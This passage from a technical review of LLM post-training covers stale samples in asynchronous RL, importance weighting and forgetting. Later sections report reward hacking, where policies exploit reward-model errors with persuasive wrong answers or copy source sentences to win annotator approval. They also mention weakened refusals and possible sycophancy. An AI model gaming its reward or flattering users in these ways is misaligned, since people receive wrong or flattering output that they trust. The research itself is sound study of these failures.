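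This seems to conflict with the finding by Tang and colleagues that shuffling harmed SFT on winners less than it harmed a contrastive loss. But Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Noukhovitch and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of training. Old winners pull the policy back towards an earlier version, so SFT may move the policy slowly while still improving it by the usual amount for a given KL divergence.

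Staleness hurt larger policies less. At 410 million parameters, the runs with $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ ended far from the best results, while at 2.8 billion even the run with $N = 64$ came close. Using a larger reward model did not reduce the effect of staleness. If the trend with policy size continues, staleness should matter less for current models than these experiments suggest, but three small model sizes are weak evidence for that.

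### Training and generating at the same time

Noukhovitch and colleagues used these results to justify asynchronous training, which generates responses and trains the policy at the same time on separate processors. In their version, the policy always trains on responses that are one update old. They trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO, both synchronously and asynchronously. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time with either method, up from 31.8% before training. The asynchronous run took 38% less time.

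On GSM8K, where a program checks the answers, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.2% accuracy after 218 minutes of synchronous training and 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training.

A developer can also make several updates on each response, which helps when generation is the bottleneck. In the summarisation task, two or three updates per batch raised the win rate of the two smaller policies for a given number of summaries. But at all three sizes, the policy drifted further from its starting point to reach the same win rate. When training is the bottleneck, the developer can instead use the spare processors to generate extra responses. The researchers generated four summaries per post and trained on only the best and the worst. This doubled the reward gap within a pair, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many updates, but it again drifted further.

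### Where staleness comes from in large runs

Large runs depart from exact on-policy training for several reasons at once. The simplest is that developers split each batch of responses into several updates. Processors generate text efficiently only when they generate many responses together. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single processor running a 7-billion-parameter model generated text faster as it handled more responses at a time, up to about 256. As the short responses finish, the batch shrinks and the processor becomes less efficient. A developer with many processors therefore generates enough responses for 8, 16 or 32 updates in one batch, and the policy has changed before the last of those updates.

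Asynchronous training adds to the samples' age when the generators run ahead of the trainer. Lambert notes that it also makes a run easier to spread across several data centres, because the sites can exchange weights less often. The responses are older when the gaps between exchanges are longer.

A long response can also span several updates. In Piché and colleagues' system, the generators pause briefly to load new weights and then continue their half-written responses. Successive policies therefore write different parts of a single response, and its earliest tokens come from the oldest policy. The maximum staleness, in updates, is the time it takes to write a response divided by the time an update takes, rounded up. If a long response takes five minutes to write and an update takes 30 seconds, its first tokens are 10 updates old when it is finished and its last tokens are nearly fresh.

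Piché and colleagues compared this system with ordinary alternation between generating and training, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and math problems with checkable answers. Alternation was stable with up to 32 updates per batch and diverged with 64. The new system reached the same reward about twice as fast as alternation with 32 updates per batch. Its oldest tokens were older than any in the alternating runs, but by the paper's measure of mismatch, its data was about as close to on-policy as the data from alternation with 8 updates per batch. The age of the oldest token can therefore misrepresent how stale a batch is.

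The lag between the weights that generate responses and the weights being trained is avoidable. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that overlaps generation and training while remaining strictly on-policy. Training can begin on the responses that finish first while the model is still generating the others, provided that the weights don't change until the whole batch has been processed. The generating and training software may still assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

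### How small differences compound

Suppose an older policy $\mu$ wrote a response and the current policy $\pi_\theta$ trains on it. The importance ratio compares the probabilities that the two give to the response:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = w_1 \cdot w_2 \cdots w_T$$

where $w_t$ is the ratio for token $t$. Multiplying each response's update by $\rho(y)$ makes the average over old responses equal to the average over fresh ones. For example, if the old policy gave the remark about protein 30% of the time and the current policy gives it 10% of the time, 100 old responses contain about 30 such remarks. Each counts for a third, so together they count for 10, as they would in a fresh sample.

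The difficulty is that the ratio is a product over every token. If the current policy gives each token of a 500-token response a probability 1% higher than the old policy did, the ratio is

$$1.01^{500} \approx 145$$

If each probability is 1% lower, the ratio is about 1/152. Two policies that look almost the same token by token can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 in the probability they assign to a whole response. This is the worst case, in which every difference has the same direction. If the differences are random, they mostly cancel and the ratio typically stays between 0.8 and 1.25. Over 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning problem, random differences of 1% typically change the ratio by a factor of up to 2.7, while a 1% increase at every token would multiply it by about $10^{43}$.

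On average over the old policy's responses, the ratio is exactly 1. But that average can hide a very uneven distribution, with most responses below 1 and a few far above it. Piché and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size. For $n$ responses, its value as a share of the sample is

$$\frac{(\rho_1 + \dots + \rho_n)^2}{n\,(\rho_1^2 + \dots + \rho_n^2)}$$

Fresh responses all have a ratio of 1, so the share is 100%. If 99 responses have a ratio of 1 and the hundredth has a ratio of 50, the share falls to 8.5%. That one response dominates the update, so the batch's estimate is about as noisy as one from eight or nine fresh responses.

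Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio to limit the effect of large weights. With a cap of 5, the one large weight in this example falls from 50 to 5, and the effective share rises to 87%. The average becomes much less noisy, but it is no longer exactly right because the capped response counts for too little. Piché and colleagues used a cap of 5 in their runs.

PPO and GRPO avoid most of the compounding by using a separate ratio for each token. A 1% difference then gives a weight of 1.01, far inside the usual clipping range. This doesn't account for the fact that the current policy might not have written the text before the token. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the usual justification for per-token ratios also assumes that every token has its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives the whole response a single one. For that reason, they ran GRPO only with fresh responses.

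Clipping restrains how far an update can push the policy, while truncated importance sampling corrects for the data having come from an older policy and caps that correction to reduce noise. Suppose a good token had a probability of 10% under the old policy and now has 40%, a ratio of 4. PPO leaves the token out of the update because its probability has already risen beyond the clipping range. Truncated importance sampling with a cap of 5 gives it a weight of 4, because the current policy would produce it four times as often. For a bad token with the same ratio, PPO also applies the full weight of 4, with no upper limit if the ratio were higher.

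### The same weights, different probabilities

This mismatch between programs can be large. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in vLLM, a common program for generation, and in FSDP, a common one for training, and compared the probabilities they computed for the same tokens. Most were close, but for some tokens vLLM computed a probability of 1 and FSDP computed 0.

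A token can do a lot of harm if its probability was near 1 when it was sampled but the training software computes a probability near 0. The token should have almost no effect on training, because its probability can hardly rise any further. But the gradient that raises a token's probability is largest when the computed probability is near 0. The importance ratio corrects this by dividing the training software's probability by the sampling probability, which gives the token almost no weight.

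The mismatch comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In the software that generates text, the order depends partly on how many requests are being handled at once. When the company asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, it got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

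Tang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. When they ran the same training twice on identical tokens, the statistics of the two runs differed by about 0.1%, and the gap slowly grew. The final policies were about equally good. The effect may be larger when the policy trains on its own output, because a small error can change which token comes next.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report when the mismatch matters in a later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*. The largest gaps in a response grew with its length and with how differently the two programs divided the work among processors. The mismatch made training of the 32-billion-parameter model unstable on hard mathematics problems, but it was possibly negligible for a model of the same size on GSM8K, which is much easier. Making vLLM more precise narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They expect a wider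 gap in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, because a small numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses.

PPO's usual clipping doesn't detect this problem. Common training libraries recalculate the old probabilities with the training software before they compute PPO's ratio. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is therefore exactly 1 for every token, even if the generating software assigned very different probabilities. Yao and colleagues add a separate factor, which is the training software's probability divided by the generating software's, up to a cap. In their tests on GSM8K, this was the only correction that worked consistently. Without a cap, a few large ratios made training unstable. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small mismatch, the correction didn't always help but did no harm.

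Thinking Machines compared importance weighting with removing the mismatch between the generation and training programs altogether. Its engineers rewrote the software so that both programs gave bit-for-bit identical probabilities, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. With neither fix, the reward collapsed partway through, around the same time as a spike in the KL divergence between the two programs. Training went smoothly both with importance weighting, where the KL divergence stayed around 0.001, and with identical probabilities, where it was exactly zero. In this test, exact on-policy training had no visible advantage over nearly on-policy training with a correction, though the comparison covers only one run of each kind. Identical arithmetic also slowed generation, which took 42 seconds on a speed test where the standard software needed 26.

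The correction has become common. Yao and colleagues list several training libraries that adopted it within weeks of their first report. One of the most widely used libraries, verl, now offers it for any mismatch between the policy that generated the data and the one being trained. The slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* also list a more precise number format as an option. For mixture-of-experts models, developers can record which sub-networks handled each token during generation and reuse them in training.

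Yao and colleagues also use the correction to deliberately go further off-policy. Generation took about 70% of the time in their largest runs. Storing the generator's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 makes it faster but widens the mismatch, and performance fell when they did this without the correction. With the correction, training with the 8-bit generator matched corrected training with the 16-bit one. It also beat uncorrected training with the 16-bit generator, which is nominally on-policy but still has a mismatch.

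### The distance moved matters more than the number of updates

The number of updates is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, because each update moves it further when the learning rate is higher. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the generator, which was 8, 16 or 32. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without any extra correction for stale responses. The table shows how many updates each run lasted before its reward collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

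| Learning rate | Refreshed every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Runs were stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. A developer who wants to refresh half as often should therefore halve the learning rate. The pattern makes sense if the collapse comes from the distance between the old policy and the new one, which grows with both quantities.

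The runs that collapsed all did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, regardless of the refresh interval. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. At the lowest rate in the table, the run with the longest interval improved at first and collapsed only after 320 updates, so a shorter test would have missed the collapse. When Song and colleagues cut the learning rate by another fifth, the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable for about 1,400 updates.

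These laws come from small models and, for most settings, a single run. The limits also vary between systems. Piché and colleagues trained stably with 32 updates per batch at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the product of those two numbers is at least ten times Song and colleagues' limit. They used a larger model, a different algorithm and capped importance weights, and it isn't clear which of these kept training stable. Song and colleagues found that collapse took twice as long in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as in the Llama models at the same learning rate.

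Other recent work raises the limit by changing the algorithm. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that effective sample size reliably predicted when stale responses would make updates too noisy. Their method lowers the learning rate when effective sample size falls, and it remained stable on mathematics and general reasoning tasks with responses 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO in competition mathematics and programming while using fewer samples. If that result holds more widely, the staleness limit comes largely from using algorithms designed for fresh data, rather than from the age of the responses itself.

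*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) provides evidence to the contrary. A system like the one Piché and colleagues built consistently beat the older approach of alternating between generating and training. It also had a higher ceiling, meaning the performance that a run approaches as it gets more computing time. Very few other design choices changed the ceiling. The paper attributes the difference to training closer to the current policy. If that is right, stale data can lower the ceiling as well as slow training. But responses up to 4 and up to 8 updates old did equally well in this system, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation, and the researchers made 8 their standard setting. The way responses of different ages are mixed may matter more than their maximum age.

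### From checkable answers to human preferences

Most of the evidence on software mismatch and long lags comes from mathematics and programming, where the checker stays reliable as the policy changes. A reward model may not. As the online policies trained by Tang and colleagues drifted from the original dataset, their preference model became less accurate on the new responses. With human preferences, then, fresher responses can come with worse labels, which should reduce the benefit of keeping them fresh. (The age of the labels themselves is a separate matter.)

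Preference training benefits from shorter responses, which give small differences less room to compound. The chatbot answers in *Asynchronous RLHF* averaged about 290 tokens, whereas a solution to a hard mathematics problem can run to thousands. The largest mismatches may therefore be mainly a problem for reasoning tasks.

Only Lanchantin and colleagues compare mathematics and chat directly, and their results suggest that chat needs fresher samples, since refreshing every 100 updates worked for mathematics but not for chat. The two tasks had different settings and very different numbers of prompts, so the kind of reward may not be the cause. For preferences, there is good evidence that responses one update old are as useful as fresh ones, and fairly good evidence that this holds up to about 10 updates with DPO. The standard setting of 8 updates for reasoning tasks is within that range. Beyond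 it, the results for preferences depend on the algorithm and the size of the policy, and none of these studies tested lags of 100 updates or more on a large model with human judges.

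## Differences in forgetting, generalisation, diversity and over-optimisation

Two models that score equally on the task they were trained for can still differ in other ways. One may have lost earlier abilities or stopped refusing dangerous requests, or it may give nearly the same answer every time. Much of the evidence on these side effects comes from tasks with demonstrations or checkable answers, so it applies only indirectly to training on human preferences.

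### What a model loses when it learns something new

Training a neural network on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning cause this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. With SFT, the model learned to imitate demonstrations. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Training harder usually increases both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. GRPO improved on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores only with substantial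 losses, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the old tasks.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using tasks with checkable answers. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following IFEval's exact instructions, answering MMLU's knowledge questions, or solving Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. For SFT, the models imitated correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the training task and "loss" is the average fall on other tasks, both in percentage points.

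| Model and method | IFEval gain | Loss | MMLU gain | Loss | Countdown gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
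| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chat performance also fell with SFT. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training on Countdown. Afterwards it was 42.0% with GRPO and 0.0% with SFT. The zero probably doesn't mean that the model had lost all its knowledge, since a model that had learned to answer everything like a number puzzle would also lose every chat comparison.

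*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct. In a simple classifier, SFT also fits the style of the demonstrations, which can shift the model's decisions on older tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards all correct answers equally avoids this interference, at least under the paper's idealised conditions.

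### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. Many policies can usually solve a task, some much closer to the starting model than others.

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly in one wording 60% of the time, correctly in another wording 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives 86% for the first wording and 14% for the second. The KL divergence of this policy from the starting model is 0.36, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. If the demonstrations all use the second wording, SFT moves towards a policy that always uses it, which is also always right but has a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, policy-gradient training converges to the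 always-right policy closest to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes that the class of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in the class. This is not generally true of neural networks.

In a test of this idea, a small image classifier first trained on pictures of clothing learned to tell odd digits from even ones. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and reinforcement learning. Changes in the network's weights or internal activations accounted for 34% to 58%. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training can therefore preserve old abilities if its targets are close enough to what the model already does.

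The relationship is weaker in language models. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, and Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model drifted further when it imitated another model than when it imitated itself, but forgot less. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student's own responses. Drift was almost equal by a different measure, but SFT retained 83% of the model's earlier performance and distillation 95%. These results show that forgetting doesn't depend only on the amount of drift on the new task.

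### On-policy data or negative examples?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains a model on its own responses and makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| Source of the responses | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
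| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

The two on-policy methods forgot little, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended heavily on the source of the responses and little on whether training included wrong answers. But SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, and SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, so the test doesn't show what offline DPO on the policy's own responses would do.

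Chen and colleagues also ruled out GRPO's KL penalty and its advantage estimates as explanations for its low forgetting. GRPO forgot similarly little with and without the KL penalty, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, run without the advantage estimates, also forgot little, but this is weaker evidence because it often learned much less than GRPO. On Countdown, for example, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

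They also tested how fresh the responses have to be. As with staleness, nearly on-policy data was good enough. SFT on correct responses from the starting model caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

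The choice of target does not easily explain why SFT on the starting model's own responses caused severe forgetting. Removing a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct policy closest to the original model, so SFT on the remaining answers should aim at the policy that Shenfeld and colleagues recommend. But the dataset held at most five responses per prompt, and a model trained too hard on them can move well past that target. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but left the model less accurate than one trained with GRPO, even after ten passes.

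### The case for the learning rate

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, 2026) argue that learning rate, rather than on-policy data, controls forgetting. They trained small Llama models to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every next token on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Because the supervision came from the teacher rather than from preferences or a checker, they could vary whether the student or the teacher wrote the text and keep everything else the same. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text. In a finer test on Countdown, the student forgot slightly less when it trained on the teacher's text.

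This is the cleanest test of on-policy data, and it shows that such data alone doesn't protect a model from forgetting. It doesn't overturn the comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning, though. A teacher that supplies a probability for every possible token gives far more guidance than a demonstration or a reward, which may be why the lower learning rate reduced accuracy so little under forward KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared many settings for each method, and SFT still caused more forgetting at equal accuracy. The learning rate probably explains part of the gap in studies that tuned less carefully.

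Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget a good deal. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests were too easy because models may have seen similar problems before. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on a sequence of five recent tasks, most with checkable answers. The table compares average accuracy measured just after training on each task with average accuracy at the end of the sequence.

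| Method | Straight after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |

GRPO lost about half as much as SFT, and GSPO about two thirds as much. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty limits drift on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting comes from drift on earlier ones. Limiting the first kind of drift limits the second only if the tasks are similar. They propose limiting how much the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks can change. With that limit, a model's average score was 69.7 straight after each task and 67.3 at the end.

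If the developer still has the old data, mixing it in is a simpler remedy for forgetting. In the idealised model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour, while SFT on a dataset with 10% old examples keeps it at a 10% share.

### Forgetting after preference training

With preference data, whether a model learns by imitating responses or contrasting them may matter more than whether training is offline or online. In the multilingual experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SFT on translated demonstrations in seven languages lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points and those of the smaller aya-3B by 3.8 to 11.3 points, depending on the language. DPO on each model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, never lowered scores by more than 1.3 points.

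Changing who wrote the responses didn't reverse this. When EuroLLM was trained on aya-3B's responses in all the languages together, it lost 3.4 to 10.3 points after SFT on the best ones, but at most 0.7 after DPO. After SFT on its own best responses, aya-3B still lost 4.5 to 10.5 points. These results seem to contradict the four-way test, in which models trained with an offline contrastive loss forgot as much as those trained with SFT. But Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO, so we can't tell from their results whether DPO's loss or its smaller steps protected the models.

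In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. They trained seven models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks of knowledge, default behaviour and reliability. SFT on demonstrations lowered scores by 12.7% on average from the starting models. DPO on preference pairs lowered them by 2.4% to 2.7%, including in a test that controlled for differences in the data. DPO after SFT recovered some of the loss. In medium-sized models trained on legal data, GRPO and DPO caused about the same average forgetting, although some models became worse at tasks such as following formats or using tools.

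DPO doesn't always preserve general abilities so well. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites experiments by Thakkar and colleagues in which DPO on a mixture of preference datasets damaged general abilities much more than SFT did. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and two related methods lowered accuracy on commonsense multiple-choice questions. Some of the models gave the text of an option instead of choosing one, or replied that they didn't know, so at least part of the loss came from failing to answer in the required format.

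### Generalisation to new problems

Forgetting is the loss of abilities a model already had, which is separate from how well its new learning generalises to unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared SFT with PPO-based RLHF, which used preferences, on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to inputs unlike the training data, but its responses to a given prompt were much less varied.

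*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task, both with checkable answers. In one test, models learned the card game with every face card worth 10, then had to play with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Models trained with reinforcement learning could apply what they had learned to the new rule, while those trained with SFT tended to memorise the old one. Like Kirk and colleagues, Chu and colleagues compared complete methods, so their results don't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

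Piskorz and colleagues do isolate the effect of on-policy training, and their results partly agree. On-policy training gave no consistent advantage on ordinary test problems, but it helped student models solve harder versions of Countdown with either direction of KL divergence. This advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so a developer who plans to use that kind of reinforcement learning may gain little from on-policy training beforehand.

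Zhang and colleagues tested EuroLLM on three languages that were not in their training data. SFT on demonstrations lowered its scores by 5.7 points in Norwegian, 8.2 in Portuguese and 5.2 in Swedish. Offline DPO on its own responses raised them by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The model probably knew these languages already, so the results are better evidence that DPO avoids damage than that it teaches something general.

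### Where the variety goes

The KL-penalised objective can reduce diversity regardless of how responses are sampled, because its optimal policy is less varied when $\beta$ is small. In the egg example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gave the three answers 46%, 42% and 12% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same rewards, it gives the cooking times in 99.99% of responses. Offline DPO has the same optimal policy, so in theory it should lose just as much diversity.

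The distillation experiments support this. Piskorz and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, which rises when a model tries different approaches. Forward KL raised pass@k more than reverse KL did, which fits the description of forward KL as mode-covering. The direction of KL had a clearer effect than the source of the text.

SFT minimises forward KL on its data, but it can still make a model's output more uniform if the data are uniform. Thede and colleagues found that after SFT, responses from Llama and Gemma models were more than a third shorter on average, and their lengths varied less. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, repeated SFT on correct answers also reduced variety, even though those answers were newly generated.

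### How a policy finds its reward model's errors

A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the starting model writes and still become a poor guide during training. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are good and nearly all the rest are poor, and the reward model correctly scores these 1 and 0. The remaining one in a thousand is wrong but persuasive, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2. The table shows the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective as the penalty weakens.

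| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Average score | Good answers | Persuasive wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 73% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.02 | 92% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.98 | 2% | 98% |

The score keeps rising, but the share of good answers rises and then collapses. In practice, a policy finds the error by sampling. Among 100,000 rollouts from the starting model, about 100 would be persuasive wrong answers. Each would receive a large advantage, so the policy would produce such answers more often, and they would be reinforced again. A fixed dataset would contain very few of them, and if people had labelled them, some would have noticed that they were wrong.

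Gao and colleagues (2023) measured this pattern in RLHF and fitted a curve to it. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality changes by about

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back at its starting level by about 55.

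### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect offline training to prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this with human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

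Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell under all three losses. With a weak penalty, models often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The curve for RLHF also fit the offline results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Small models declined soonest. Performance declined least with IPO, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

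The cause must be different, because offline policies never sample during training and no reward model scores their mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the preference pairs, which leave the problem under-constrained. This agrees with coverage theory. Offline training doesn't steer the policy towards errors, but it doesn't correct the policy when it moves towards one either.

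DPO can also learn a shortcut from the labels, because annotators often prefer longer responses and DPO tends to exaggerate this preference. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only problem. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, a model's accuracy at ranking pairs had almost no relation to the quality of its writing, so a developer can't detect the decline from the usual training statistics.

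Offline training therefore seems to change the form of reward hacking more than it protects against it. Rafailov and colleagues didn't run PPO for comparison. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training directly and found that quality eventually fell with both, but peaked higher with online training. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that live scoring in their small online run created a feedback loop that amplified the reward model's biases, but they didn't test that explanation.

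### Refusals and harmful requests

Forgetting and over-optimisation can both weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *CapTrack*, DPO on legal data made models refuse unsafe requests less often, by 1.1% on average for Qwen models and 7.1% for Llama models. SFT had the opposite effect on some models, which refused too much. On harmless tasks with incomplete instructions, compliance fell by 17.5% for Llama models and 54.9% for Gemma models, mainly because small and medium-sized models declined to answer. A single refusal rate across both kinds of request would obscure this difference.

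On-policy training doesn't preserve refusals if the reward favours something else. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that GRPO on UltraFeedback made responses much longer and led models to answer harmful requests in more detail. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on SafeRLHF, where the preference labels did cover safety, PPO made nearly every response safe, and offline DPO came close after extra SFT and better filtering of the pairs. Refusals seem to depend at least as much on what the labels reward as on whether the responses are on-policy.

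The forgetting studies provide less evidence about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Chen and colleagues tested on two safety datasets, one built from jailbreaks, but reported only an average across all their tests. Neither *CapTrack* nor *RL's Razor* measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If annotators reward agreement, a model could plausibly learn it from either method, since PPO would reward agreeable responses among the model's own samples and DPO would train on agreeable responses that annotators preferred.

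## What developers have done with human feedback

Most of the experiments so far replaced human judgement with a reward model, an AI judge or a program that checks answers. Developers who want a model to suit people also need judgements from people. Lambert says the main difficulties with preference data are the cost and effort of collecting it and the need to collect it on responses from the model in training. Ideally, people would judge the current policy's latest responses at every step. OpenAI came close to this in 2019 and then gave it up.

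### Labelling while the model trains

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model learned to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators saw four responses at a time and picked the best. In the offline version, they judged only the original model's responses, before PPO began. In the online version, they also judged new responses during PPO, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far.

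A run used 2 million responses and paused whenever the annotators fell behind. Labelling was heaviest at the start, so three quarters of the labels collected during training arrived in the first half. If the retrainings split these labels into 20 equal parts, the last reward model was used for the final 22% of the run, or about 870 batches of summaries. Even in this run, the judgements were fairly old by the end.

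The table shows how often annotators preferred the online version when both had the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels | Online version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 71%, for Reddit. Fresh labels made no difference to style, where 5,000 labels worked as well as 20,000. They seemed to help with summarisation, but this is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit posts, for example, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

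The online model also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which the researchers didn't want. It did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that annotators checked mainly for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Online collection made this kind of labeling harder to catch, because the reward model might already have trained on a careless annotator's labels before anyone noticed.

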